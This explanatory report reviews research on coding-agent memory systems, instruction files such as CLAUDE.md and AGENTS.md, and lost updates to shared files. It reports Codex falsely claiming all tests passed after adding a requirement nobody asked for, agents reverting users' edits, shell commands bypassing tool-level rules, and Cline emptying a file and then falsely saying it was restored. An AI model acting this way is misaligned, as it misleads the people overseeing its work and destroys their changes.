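Supporters of files often cite Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (August 2025). Letta, which sells a platform for agents with memory, put the conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark into a file and gave an agent tools to search it. Letta reported that the agent, using GPT-4o mini, answered 74.0% of the questions correctly. Mem0 had reported 68.5% for the best version of its product, which used a graph.

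Mem0 and Letta were already in a dispute over a LoCoMo score that Mem0 had published for MemGPT, an earlier system by Letta's team. Letta could not work out how Mem0 had run the test. Both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome.

LoCoMo measures how well a system finds facts in a long, finished conversation. An AI generated the conversations, each between two fictional speakers over many dated sessions. Some questions need only one fact, while others require combining several, working out when something happened, or drawing an inference. The benchmark doesn't test whether an agent saves the right things as it works, or whether remembering them helps it finish a job.

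Letta's test also didn't compare files with embeddings, because Letta's software automatically computed embeddings for the file and the agent had to begin with a similarity search. After that, the agent could search by meaning or by exact text as often as it liked. In Letta's example, an agent asked how a man named Calvin stays motivated after setbacks can shorten the question to "Calvin motivation setbacks" before searching. The result is better evidence for letting an agent search repeatedly than for any way of storing text. Letta similarly argues that an agent's skill with its search tools matters more than whether they use a graph or a vector database.

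The 68.5% came from Mem0's own setup, so storage wasn't the only difference between the two tests. Both scores are also out of date. In a November 2026 test by Fu and colleagues, Mem0 scored 80.3% on LoCoMo with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The same model scored 84.2% with no memory system, by reading the whole conversation. Because LoCoMo's conversations fit in the context window, the benchmark provides little evidence about memory stores that are too large to fit.

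### One model for every system

A fairer test gives every memory system the same model. *MEME* (2026) did this with gpt-4.1-mini, which both managed the memories and answered the questions. It used 100 invented histories of about 35,000 tokens each, half about a person's life and half about a software project. Six kinds of question covered exact recall, combining facts, listing a fact's past values, forgetting on request, and two kinds of indirect change. The table shows average accuracy and the cost per history, including both building the memory and answering from it:

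| System | What it stores | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-flat | One Markdown file that the model edits | 42% | $0.05 |
| No memory system | Nothing; the model reads the whole history | 41% | $0.16 |
| Embedding search | The original text in pieces, with embeddings | 33% | $0.03 |
| Mem0 | Facts extracted by a model | 28% | $0.11 |
| BM25 | The original text, ranked by matching words | 25% | $0.04 |
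| Karpathy Wiki | Daily logs and articles in Markdown | 10% | $1.39 |
| Graphiti | A graph of linked facts | 3% | $0.55 |

The single file did best, but a wiki of Markdown files came second to last, so the format can't explain the result. The wiki's model extracts knowledge into daily logs, then periodically compiles them into articles. The wiki reproduced exact details in only 11% of cases, compared with 94% for the single file, probably because each rewrite lost some of them. The histories are also so short that a million-token window could hold 28 of them, so the single file's success is little evidence of how well one would work after growing for years.

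Fu and colleagues also used one model throughout, GPT-6 Luna, to compare SOMEM with six other memory systems. SOMEM, which keeps the original records next to the agent's own Markdown notes, had the highest overall score on all three benchmarks. This table includes its closest rivals and Mem0:

| System | LoCoMo | BEAM-100K | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOMEM | 89.0% | 54.0% | 76.5% |
| E-mem | 86.3% | 43.4% | 65.2% |
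| Mem0 | 80.3% | 49.0% | 72.8% |
| LightMem | 78.0% | 43.5% | 74.5% |
| Whole history in the window | 84.2% | 50.9% | 65.8% |

BEAM-100K and LongMemEval-S also test memory of long conversations, including facts that changed along the way. SOMEM's lead over the best alternative is only two to three percentage points, and the storage may not be the cause. SOMEM lets the model choose between BM25 and embedding search and keep searching, for up to 20 turns on LoCoMo, while each alternative uses its own retrieval method. Switching the model from GPT-6 Luna to DeepSeek V4 Flash made a much bigger difference, raising SOMEM's score on LongMemEval-S from 76.5% to 90.2%.

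### The case for searching the original text

Fu and colleagues left out an obvious comparison, an ordinary similarity search over the unedited conversation. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) uses that search as the baseline for all other systems. The baseline splits each history into pieces, computes their embeddings and lets the model search twice. The paper tests 11 memory systems on three benchmarks with three models. It uses the same embedding model for all the systems and adjusts most of them to retrieve a comparable share of their stored text.

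The dedicated systems beat the plain search in only 9 of the 99 comparisons, and never on LongMemEval-S. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the plain search scored 90.0% on that benchmark and the best dedicated systems scored 84.0%. OpenViking, which organizes memories in a file tree, scored 63.0%. The GPT-5.6 Luna scores come from a fifth of the questions, but OpenViking was also more than 20 points behind the plain search with the other two models, which answered all of them.

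This is the strongest result for a database in any of these studies, though it doesn't favor every kind of database. Most of the systems that lost also search by embedding or follow links in a graph. Like OpenViking, they use a model or program to process the conversation before anyone asks a question, and may discard the answer in doing so. He and colleagues traced a sample of facts into the finished memories and found that PlugMem, a graph-based system, had kept 79.6% of them intact.

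A stored fact is useful only if the search can find it. MemoryOS kept 98.4% of the sampled facts intact but scored eight points lower than the plain search on LongMemEval-S with the mid-sized model, Qwen3.6-27B. He et al. found that evidence was split across several memories, mixed with unrelated material, or reworded so that it no longer resembled the question.

Their remedy was to search the original history along with the memories and rank the results together. This raised the score of a system called SimpleMem on LongMemEval-S from 73.6% to 82.8%, slightly above the plain search at 81.4%. SOMEM also relied more on the original records than on the agent's organized notes. Its LoCoMo score fell from 89.0% to 80.3% without the records, but only to 86.0% without the notes.

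Some systems lose the assistant's side of the conversation. On LongMemEval-S questions about something the assistant had said, SOMEM scored 99.1%, Mem0 76.8% and LightMem 25.0%. A coding agent's notes could have the same gap if the agent records what Priya asked for but not the explanation it gave in reply. The explanation would then be only in the session's transcript.

### What agents gain from organized folders

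People who recommend memory files often assume that an agent can keep a growing folder organized, and that the organization helps the agent later. Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested both assumptions in *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents*. They divided the work among three agents that share one folder of Markdown files. A management agent sorts new material into the folder. A search agent answers questions from it and cites its sources. An execution agent carries out tasks, and its record of each attempt becomes material for reusable skills.

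Facts and skills have the same file format. Each file starts with a header, which an agent sees first when it lists or searches the files. Headings divide the text below into narrower subjects, and markers link each fact to its source. In the ferry project, the management agent might record a complaint about ticket prices in payments/refunds.md, with a marker pointing to the conversation in which Priya mentioned it.

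Zhou and colleagues compared this arrangement with two simpler ones. One saved the material word for word, and the other split it into chunks and retrieved them. They used long conversations and embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in an environment such as a simulated house. They also varied the amount of material, the agents' tools, and the strength of the models that managed and searched the folder. They tracked answer quality, cost, and the condition of the folder as the memory grew.

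The organized folders roughly halved the work needed for retrieval when there was a lot of material, but they didn't make any agent's answers more accurate. No arrangement gave the best answers in every case. This makes sense if an agent keeps searching until it finds what it needs, because the organization then affects how long the search takes but not the answer.

For the embodied tasks, the best form of memory depended on the model that used it. A strong execution agent did best with word-for-word records of past attempts. A weak one did badly with those records, and only skills written by the strongest management agent helped it. Apparently a weak model needs the lesson written out, while a strong one can work it out from the raw record. A team that plans to run a cheap model may therefore get more from using a stronger one to write its notes.

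### What happens when the folders are removed

A separate experiment changed the folders but not the original files. Singh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Librarian Agents*, trained a model to prepare a collection of documents for questions it had not seen. The model, called the builder, can write a file that combines several documents, merge such files into a broader summary, delete files it has written, or stop. It can't delete the originals, and its files link back to them. Another model then answers questions by listing and reading files.

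To find out what the folders contributed, Singh and colleagues tried three layouts on 435 questions about 49 collections. They tested the original folders, a flat version with everything in one folder, and a shuffled version in which the folders no longer matched their contents:

| Layout | Correct answers | Tokens used to navigate |
|---|---|---|
| Original folders | 55.9% | 3,635 |
| Flat | 57.7% | 5,497 |
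| Shuffled | 51.7% | 3,612 |

Without folders, the agent used 51% more tokens on navigation and was about as accurate. The scores differed by 1.8 points, or roughly eight of the 435 questions. If the questions are independent, a score near 56% has a standard error of about 2.4 points (√(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 435)), so chance could easily explain the difference.

With shuffled folders, the agent used no more tokens than with the original ones, but it scored 4.2 points lower. It may have relied on the misleading folders and stopped searching too soon. This gap, too, could be chance, because it is less than twice the standard error. If it is real, a misfiled note does more harm than an unfiled one, because an agent with a single long list has no folders to mislead it and has to search.

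These results fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that keeping files in order reduces how much an agent has to read. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* found that nested folders led to more searches, but this need not conflict with these results because the two studies counted different things. An agent can list a single flat folder in one step, though the list can be very long, while nested folders take more steps with less to read at each. Which approach needs less processing probably depends on the number of files and on how much earlier text the model has to process again at each step.

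The trained builder as a whole did far better than either a search index or a structure computed in advance. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, its files led to answers that were 33 points more accurate on average than those from the best alternative. This result strongly supports using files but not folders, since removing the folders did not lower accuracy. The gain more likely comes from the files that combine evidence from several documents, and from training on 680 tasks from the same benchmark. The final test had only 50 tasks, but luck is an unlikely explanation because the builder also had an average gain of 31 points on another benchmark, which it had not trained on. Ordinary coding agents have had no such training in writing files for later use.

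### How the results change with size

Zhou and colleagues also found that all but the strongest management agent failed to keep their memory folders organized as they grew. In the ferry project, a weaker agent might start with a folder called payments, later add one called billing, and then file notes about refunds in both. A similarity search over the text would be less affected, because it doesn't use the folders. Even so, accumulated memory helped every model in the study, and early memories remained useful.

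Zhou and colleagues gave some agents a command line and others a fixed set of functions like those in Anthropic's memory tool. Changing only the tools altered the structure of the agents' folders as much as changing the model did. This complicates every comparison between files and databases, even those that use the same model throughout, since a file system may score badly because its agent has poor tools for searching and moving files.

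Benchmarks also involve far less text than a large company's database. At ten tokens per file name, the names of a million files would take up ten million tokens, ten times the largest context window in Claude Code. An agent could still search the files one folder at a time or by keyword, but it would depend heavily on good organization or an index. Size matters less when each search covers only one user's memories, as in RedNote's store.

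### Memory for doing work

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) notes that most published memory systems have been tested mainly on questions about conversations. It also warns that a product's score reflects private tuning, prompts and engineering as well as the basic design, so readers can't tell from a high score which part worked. To avoid this problem, it rebuilds the main designs, including retrieval, summaries and updating facts as they arrive, behind a common interface.

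Results from coding tests somewhat favor files. In *Memorix* (2026), agents with a file tree of memories prepared in advance solved 64.6% of the tasks. Agents using the best method that retrieved memories during the work solved 59.6%, and agents without memory solved 44.4%. About 15 points of the 20-point improvement therefore came from having some memory, and 5 from the choice between these two methods.

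He and colleagues got mixed results for other kinds of work when they tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with memories of past tasks. On web tasks, turning long records into short strategies could work better than retrieving the records of similar tasks. On tasks that involved using software tools, several systems did worse than plain retrieval. A long record of clicks on a website may contain little worth repeating, whereas using a tool often requires exactly the same command as last time.

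### When facts change

Databases have their clearest advantage on questions about the latest version of a fact. On the LongMemEval-S questions about updated facts, LightMem scored 91.7%, Mem0 91.0% and SOMEM 77.6%, all with GPT-6 Luna. On similar questions in BEAM-100K, Mem0 scored 58.8% and SOMEM 48.8%. SOMEM keeps old facts and original messages alongside the new ones, so the model may be finding an outdated version and stopping there. A more careful model could avoid this, and with DeepSeek V4 Flash, SOMEM scored 91.0% on the same LongMemEval-S questions.

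A file did better when the question asked for every value a fact had taken, in order. In *MEME*, the single Markdown file scored 77% on such questions, embedding search 46% and Mem0 43%. Priya would ask this kind of question to find out which package managers the ferry site has used, rather than just the one it uses now. No system was good at forgetting facts that a user asked it to remove. BM25 passed 27% of these tests, the single file 25%, Mem0 21% and embedding search 17%. To pass, a system had to know the fact before the request and stop reporting it afterward.

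All the systems did worst when a change to one fact affected another. Suppose Priya says that error reports go to her, but that they should go to Jonas if the site ever moves to a new server. Weeks later she mentions that the site has moved. If *v* is the person who gets the reports and *p* is the server, *MEME* defines the correct answer like this:

new *v* = rule(new *p*), if the conversation contains a rule

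new *v* = uncertain, if it doesn't

The right answer is Jonas. If Priya had never mentioned a rule, the agent should say that it no longer knows who gets the reports. Across the six memory systems, average accuracy was 3% when there was a rule and 2% when there wasn't. With the single file, it was 5% and 6%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91% on the whole benchmark when it received only the relevant facts, so the questions were not too hard. Most systems had stored both the rule and the change, but either the search didn't return the change or the model didn't apply it.

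Better prompts, deeper searches and most of the stronger models didn't solve the problem. The largest improvement came from having Opus 4.7 maintain the single file. When it saved a change, it also worked out the consequences and wrote the new values into the file, so a later search could find the answer directly. In the ferry example, it would replace Priya's name with Jonas's when it saved the news of the move. This only partly closed the gap, and it cost about 23 times as much as the standard setup.

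## When a person changes the file, does the agent behave differently?

Usually it does, at least to the extent of following the new line. Suppose Priya adds this line to the ferry site's CLAUDE.md: "Add an entry to CHANGELOG.md for every change that customers will notice." She could then measure whether the agent writes the entries, whether it finishes sooner or costs less to run, and how many of its changes work. A changelog entry doesn't affect whether the code works, so the agent could follow the line every time without solving any more tasks. In many arguments about instruction files, people mix up these outcomes.

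### Following the line

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether the layout of instruction files affects how often an agent obeys them. The study used 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two existing codebases, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instruction file required the agent to begin every function (a named piece of code that does one job) it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. The comment doesn't affect how the code runs, but a program can easily check for it, and no model adds it by habit. In sessions without an instruction file, it appeared in none of 1,669 functions.

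With a file, the comment appeared in roughly two thirds of them. McMillan varied four features of the files, and none made a detectable difference:

| Feature | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25 lines: 60.0%; 100 lines: 65.2%; 250 lines: 67.7%; 500 lines: 64.0% |
| Position of the instruction | Top: 67.7%; a quarter of the way down: 63.2%; middle: 64.0%; three quarters: 64.0%; end: 61.8% |
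| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone: 67.7%; with AGENTS.md: 68.2%; with two more files in subfolders: 61.7% |
| A contradicting line in another file | Absent: 63.7%; present: 64.1% |

The data favor "no effect" for file length and contradiction, but for position and number of files they rule out only differences of more than about six percentage points. Anthropic says that agents follow instructions less reliably when a file is over 200 lines. McMillan found no sign of this up to 500 lines, though that may not hold for a file of 5,000 lines.

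The task made a much bigger difference than the layout. The agent added the comment to 84.4% of functions when it built a button and 45.1% when it reorganized a sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. With each further function, the odds that the agent would add the comment dropped by an average of 5.6%. At that rate, an agent with a 64% chance of adding the comment would have a 50% chance ten functions later. The actual decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analyzing the data, so it needs a separate test. After its first omission, the agent still added the comment to 55% of the remaining functions, which suggests that it hadn't lost the instruction altogether.

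A meaningless comment is a good test of whether the text has any effect, but not of how well agents follow harder rules, such as "Store every departure time in UTC", which requires the agent to recognize a departure time. Each session also consisted of a single request, and McMillan never varied the wording.

### The effect of wording

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four phrasings of a similar rule, which they put at the end of the instruction files for 86 Python tasks. The first was a direct order beginning "Add the comment", and the second gave the same order with a reason. The third was conditional, beginning "If you add or modify a Python function", and the fourth told the agent never to add or modify a function without the comment. A session counted as compliant only if every function had the comment, a stricter standard than McMillan's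 count of single functions.

| Model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

On every model that responded to wording, the conditional version did worse than both the direct version and the one with a reason. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that having to judge first whether the condition applies gives the agent a chance to overlook the rule. Adding a reason made no difference with Opus 5, hurt with Sonnet 5 and helped with gpt-oss-120b, so a team whose members use different agents can't tune one file for all of them.

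Each style had only one sentence, however, and the prohibition was a double negative. Sonnet 5's 17.3% may be a better measure of how it handles "never ... without" than of how it handles a plain prohibition such as "Never edit files in generated/". The last two models also ran in a different agent program, Qwen Code, so their low scores may have come from the program rather than the models.

### Instructions in real projects

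Rules that people wrote for their own projects are harder to check. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a small checking program for each instruction that should leave a visible trace in the code. They ran each program on commits that agents had made while its instruction was in force. Of 2,053 instructions, agents followed 54.4% in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in only some.

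The split is less clear than it looks, partly because half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer. Of these, 540 had only one, so they could only score 0% or 100%. Among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other. The checking programs were also unreliable: one of the researchers reviewed 94 of them and found that 71.3% tested the instruction correctly. A common error was to treat an example in the file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement.

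The study also has no comparison with agents that weren't given the instructions. If a file asks for two-space indentation and the existing code already has it, an agent would probably indent that way anyway. An agent that seemed to ignore an instruction may never have loaded the file. The 54.4% is therefore only the rate at which the code matched the instructions. Measuring how often the instructions caused the match takes a controlled experiment like McMillan's.

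### Speed and cost

The best evidence that a file can save time comes from Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They took 124 pull requests (proposed code changes) that 10 projects had already accepted, and had OpenAI's Codex make each change twice from the earlier code, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without.

With the file, the median running time fell from 98.57 to 70.34 seconds (28.64%), and median output tokens fell by 16.58%. Median input tokens rose by 3.4%, as expected, since the file itself is input. The code changes were all small, with at most 100 lines in five files. Lulla and colleagues checked 50 of the results to make sure that Codex had made a real attempt, but they didn't test whether the code worked, so some of the faster runs may also have been worse.

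Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, testing four models in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Model-generated files raised the cost of the work by 20% to 23% on average, and developer-written files raised it by up to 19%. With these files, the agents ran more tests, searched more and read more files.

These results conflict partly because the two groups measured different things. Time and output tokens can fall while the total price rises. But that can't fully explain the conflict. With a developer's file, GPT-5.2 in Codex took more steps in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests (13.6 on average instead of 12.1), while a closely related model finished sooner in Lulla and colleagues' tests. The file's contents probably matter too. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing section from generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 16%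 on one set of tasks and 21% on the other.

An instruction about tests can also save time. In one project studied in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), the AGENTS.md file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it in the prompt, and the average attempt fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066. This comes from only a handful of tasks, and Khatri found it while looking through the results afterward, but it makes sense because an agent can't know that a test suite is slow until it runs the suite or someone tells it.

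### Solving more tasks

Gloaguen and colleagues also checked whether the code worked. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of bugs in popular Python projects, none of which had instruction files. They added 138 tasks, which they called CTXBench, from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent tried the tasks without a file and with one that its own setup command had generated. On CTXBench, it also tried them with the developers' file.

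Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on CTXBench. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance. The roughly four-point gap between developers' and generated files is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.038). People often cite the first version of the paper, from February 2026, as showing that instruction files reduce success, but the latest version doesn't support that claim.

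The files changed which tools the agents used but barely changed the share of tasks they solved. The agents used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't.

Khatri tried a different comparison with Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three Python projects. The agents had no instructions, the whole AGENTS.md in the prompt, or a set of topic files to open when needed. In 288 runs, the results were:

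| Agent and model | No instructions | Whole file in the prompt | Topic files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

The test found no measurable effect, but it could have missed a large one. Khatri estimates that the design would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. It would need 120 to 200 tasks to detect a 10-point difference reliably. Running the same tasks more often would help much less than adding tasks, because most of the existing tasks were either so easy that the agent always passed or so hard that it always failed.

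Khatri found no failure that a missing fact about the project would explain. In one near miss, an agent built an entire optimization but introduced a bug. In another, an agent dealt with a login after it had expired, but the task required renewing it in advance. An instruction file can provide facts such as which command runs the tests, but it can't make an agent better at designing a feature.

Khatri also suggests that earlier studies disagreed because one used Codex and the other Claude, and a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or impossible for another. That is a problem when choosing tasks, but it can't fully explain the disagreement, because Gloaguen and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models in Codex. A simpler explanation is that the studies measured different outcomes. Agents often follow specific instructions, which can make the work shorter or longer depending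 on the instruction, but the code passes its tests about as often either way.

The tests in these studies check whether a feature works. They wouldn't detect an agent skipping the changelog or adding a library without asking, and a team may write its instruction file mainly to prevent such things.

The models tested are also no longer the newest. Lulla and colleagues used GPT-5.2-Codex, and Gloaguen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder. None of the experiments described here used Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models may follow instructions more reliably, or need them less because they find more information on their own.

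### Conflicting instructions

In McMillan's test, a second file told Claude Code not to put comments inside functions, yet the agent added the required comment just as often. This result may not hold for other conflicts between files, because the required comment was specific and came with a reason, while the opposing instruction was a general point of style. When one file asks for tabs and another for spaces, neither instruction has that advantage.

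An instruction can also conflict with the existing code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and all the code used another, such as `print` instead of `logging` for messages. They then had Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol add a feature to each project.

The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually still followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

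Xu and Wu attribute this to how the text reaches the model. The file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority so that a stranger's text can't redirect them. To test this idea, they added one sentence to the instruction file in the user's home folder, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, Codex stopped rewriting old code, and every run passed its tests.

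This is the clearest case of a small edit changing an agent's behavior. But in every project, the file was out of date, not the code. Suppose Priya has just decided to store times in UTC, but most of the ferry site's code still uses local time. With Xu and Wu's sentence in place, an agent would probably keep using local time in new code. The sentence suits a project with settled conventions better than one that is changing them.

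A rule can also conflict with the task. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents a one-page rules file and a series of small programming tasks. One rule required idempotency keys, which are labels that stop a repeated request, such as a payment, from taking effect twice. Another required the agents to do exactly what the task specified, and the tasks didn't specify these keys. Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

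In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, although its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests did pass, because it had written them for the requirement it had added. Dhuri wrote the hidden tests to favor the task over the rule and ran each combination only once, so the size of the drop is specific to this setup. Still, the drop shows that an agent can solve fewer tasks because it followed a line in the file.

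### Why an edit may change nothing

If the file loaded and the agent still behaves as before, the new line may repeat something the agent can already find out. Overviews of a project's folders, a common example, didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests. But when the researchers deleted all the other documentation, generated files raised the success rate by 2.7% on average. Text that is redundant in a well-documented project can therefore be useful in one with no README.

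Adding a vague line may leave the agent's behavior unchanged because the line doesn't specify what to do differently. Anthropic recommends writing "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly", and "Run npm test before committing" instead of "Test your changes". Vague lines are common. Of the 14,902 candidate instructions that Voria and colleagues extracted from real files, only 58.6% both stated a rule explicitly and described something an agent could do.

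Or another line may contradict it. That line could be in a file Priya rarely opens, such as the one in her home folder, or in Claude Code's built-in guidance on commits and pull requests, which a setting can turn off. The command `/doctor prompt-audit` has Claude look for contradictions and for references to files or commands that don't exist. Claude proposes edits but makes them only if the user agrees.

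### Rules that software enforces

Rewriting a line may make an agent follow it more often, but no wording guarantees that it will. Anthropic instead recommends hooks and permission settings for actions that must always or never happen.

Some of the ferry site's instructions can be enforced this way and others can't:

| Line in CLAUDE.md | How software could enforce it |
|---|---|
| Never edit files in generated/ | A permission rule or hook blocks edits in that folder |
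| Ask before adding a new outside library | A permission setting requires approval for install commands |
| Run the tests and fix whatever fails | A hook runs the tests when Claude is about to finish |
| Store every departure time in UTC | A test checks the stored times |

A rule that blocks only Claude's editing tool may let a shell command change the same files. But a working block doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Dhuri put a filter in front of a test service, and it stopped every forbidden request that reached it, whether or not the agent had a rules file.

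*ContextCov* (2026) describes a program that derives such checks from the instruction file. It splits the file into separate rules, keeps each rule with the headings above it, and has a language model turn it into a Python check. Enforcing a ban on a command requires intercepting the agent's actions, while enforcing a style rule requires analyzing the code. Some rules about a project's architecture still need a model's judgment. When someone edits the file, the program regenerates only the affected checks.

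This would let Priya keep writing ordinary sentences and still have them enforced, but the translation could be faulty. Voria and colleagues used their programs only to measure compliance, and nearly three in ten of those they reviewed didn't test the right thing. A check with the same kind of error could block legitimate work or let a violation through, so someone should read it before relying on it.

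### A before-and-after test

Anyone can test a single line on their own project. The test works best with a line whose effect is easy to see and that the agent wouldn't follow by chance, such as Priya's rule about the changelog.

1. Choose an ordinary request to which the line applies, such as "Add a button that swaps the two ports", and save it in a file called request.txt.
2. Make ten fresh copies of the project. Put the new line in the CLAUDE.md of five and leave everything else the same.
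3. Start a new session in each copy with the same request, model and version of Claude Code, alternating between copies with the line and copies without it.
4. For each run, record whether the changelog has a new entry, how long the run took, and whether the project's tests pass.

On a Mac or Linux computer, this command runs one session without further input:

```
CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_AUTO_MEMORY=1 claude -p --model sonnet \
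  --permission-mode acceptEdits < request.txt
```

The first part turns off Claude's own notes, which could otherwise carry information from one run to the next. Xu and Wu used the same setting in their experiment. The command also lets Claude edit files without asking, so Priya should run it only in copies she can throw away.

Repeated runs matter because the same agent can give different results on the same request. Suppose all five runs with the line produce a changelog entry and none of the five without it do. There are 252 ways to pick five runs out of ten. If the line had no effect, the five runs with an entry would have a 1 in 252 chance, or 0.4%, of being exactly the five with the line. Priya can therefore be fairly confident that the line works for this request.

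If the score is four out of five with the line and two out of five without it, she can't tell. Chance alone would favor the line at least that strongly about 26% of the time:

(15 × 4 + 6 × 1) ÷ 252 = 0.26

She could then run more copies, or reword the line and start again. If nearly every run produces an entry even without the line, the agent already writes entries by default.

Ten runs are enough to detect a large change in how often the agent follows a line, but they will rarely show whether it solves more tasks. Khatri's estimate of 120 to 200 tasks is a better guide for that. Priya should also repeat the test with two or three other requests, including a long one, because McMillan's agent followed the same instruction almost twice as often on one task as on another.

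## What happens when a person and an agent edit the same file?

Usually nothing goes wrong, because whoever edits second starts from the latest version. If one of them works from an old copy, saving it can erase the other's edit without an error message, which programmers call a lost update. If software combines the two edits instead, both survive, but the combined text may contradict itself. People and agents do share these files. In Zarzycki's census, about a quarter of the commits to instruction files carried an agent's signature.

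### How an edit disappears

Suppose the ferry site's CLAUDE.md begins with the line "Install packages with npm." Priya corrects it while Claude is also working on the file:

| Time | What happens | Line 1 on disk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Claude reads version 1 | Install packages with npm. |
| 10:02 | Priya changes line 1 and saves version 2 | Install packages with pnpm. |
| 10:05 | Claude adds a note to its copy of version 1 and writes the whole file back | Install packages with npm. |

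Both edits were reasonable, and neither author saw an error. Priya remembers correcting the line and has no reason to check it, but every new session now starts with the old version.

Priya can also overwrite Claude's changes. The `/memory` command opens a memory file in the user's editor, and Anthropic says the session can continue if the editor has its own window, as VS Code does. If Claude saves a note while Priya has the file open, and she then saves her older version, she erases the note. Many editors warn about this, but a user in a hurry can dismiss the warning.

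Lost updates leave little evidence. The closest documented case is a bug in Gemini CLI, which copied the user's settings file at launch and wrote that copy back when the user switched models, erasing any edits the user had made in between. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 290 public reports of agents mishandling files.

Other reports in the collection describe users losing edits in other ways. Codex used Git commands to revert several users' manual code changes, and in one case it discarded a user's unrelated edits to keep a proposed change tidy. In two other reports, Gemini CLI overwrote the history in a project's log, which the reports attribute to degraded or compressed context. A project log serves much the same purpose as a memory file. But none of the 290 summaries describes an agent saving an old copy of CLAUDE.md or MEMORY.md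 over a user's correction, so the timeline above is a plausible but undocumented risk for those files.

### When the session has the old text

The file can also be correct while the session is out of date. If Claude loaded CLAUDE.md at 9:30, Priya's correction at 10:02 is on the disk but not in the context window, and Claude may keep using npm. Starting a new session fixes this. So does typing `/compact` in Claude Code, although the summary of the conversation may still mention npm. The simplest fix is for Priya to also tell Claude about the change.

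Otherwise the old text can end up back on disk. At 11:00 Claude might fix an installation problem with npm and save the solution as a new note. A check for overwriting wouldn't catch this, because the note doesn't replace anything. The next session would have a correct CLAUDE.md and a misleading note.

### Safeguards and their gaps

Agent software protects files from lost updates in several ways:

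| Safeguard | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| Refuse to write if the file has changed | Claude Code's Edit tool; Letta, when an agent sends its memory to the server |
| Replace one passage instead of the whole file | Edit in Claude Code, replace in Gemini CLI, apply_patch in Codex, str_replace in Anthropic's memory tool |
| Lock the file or make it read-only | Letta's read_only field; read-only stores in Claude Managed Agents |
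| Keep old versions | Git, Letta, Claude Managed Agents |

Claude Code checks a file twice before editing it, according to *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, an analysis of the program's code. Before asking the user to approve the edit, it compares the file's modification time with the time Claude last read the file, so that the user doesn't review a change that is bound to fail. It checks again after approval, because the user may have taken several minutes, and this time compares both the time and the content. In the timeline above, the second check would stop the write at 10:05, and Claude would have to read version 2 and start again.

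Another program could still save the file between Claude Code's second check and its write, but this is very unlikely because Claude Code does nothing else in between. Shell commands leave a larger gap, since an agent can change a file with a command such as `sed -i`, which bypasses the Edit tool and its checks. Zhong and colleagues found that in 77 of the 290 reports, shell commands had bypassed rules that covered only an agent's built-in tools. The checks also don't cover what the agent writes after rereading the file. In one report, Claude Code rewrote a whole file when a small edit would have been enough, and dropped its table of contents.

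Replacing a single passage avoids much of this. If Claude adds its note by editing only the end of the file, Priya's correction to line 1 stays. If Claude tries to edit the line that Priya has just changed, it can't find the old text and the edit fails, as it should. What the agent does next can still damage the file. After a failed replacement, Gemini CLI has rewritten the whole file with incomplete content. Cline, another coding agent, has emptied a file when its search text didn't match, then falsely reported that it had restored the file.

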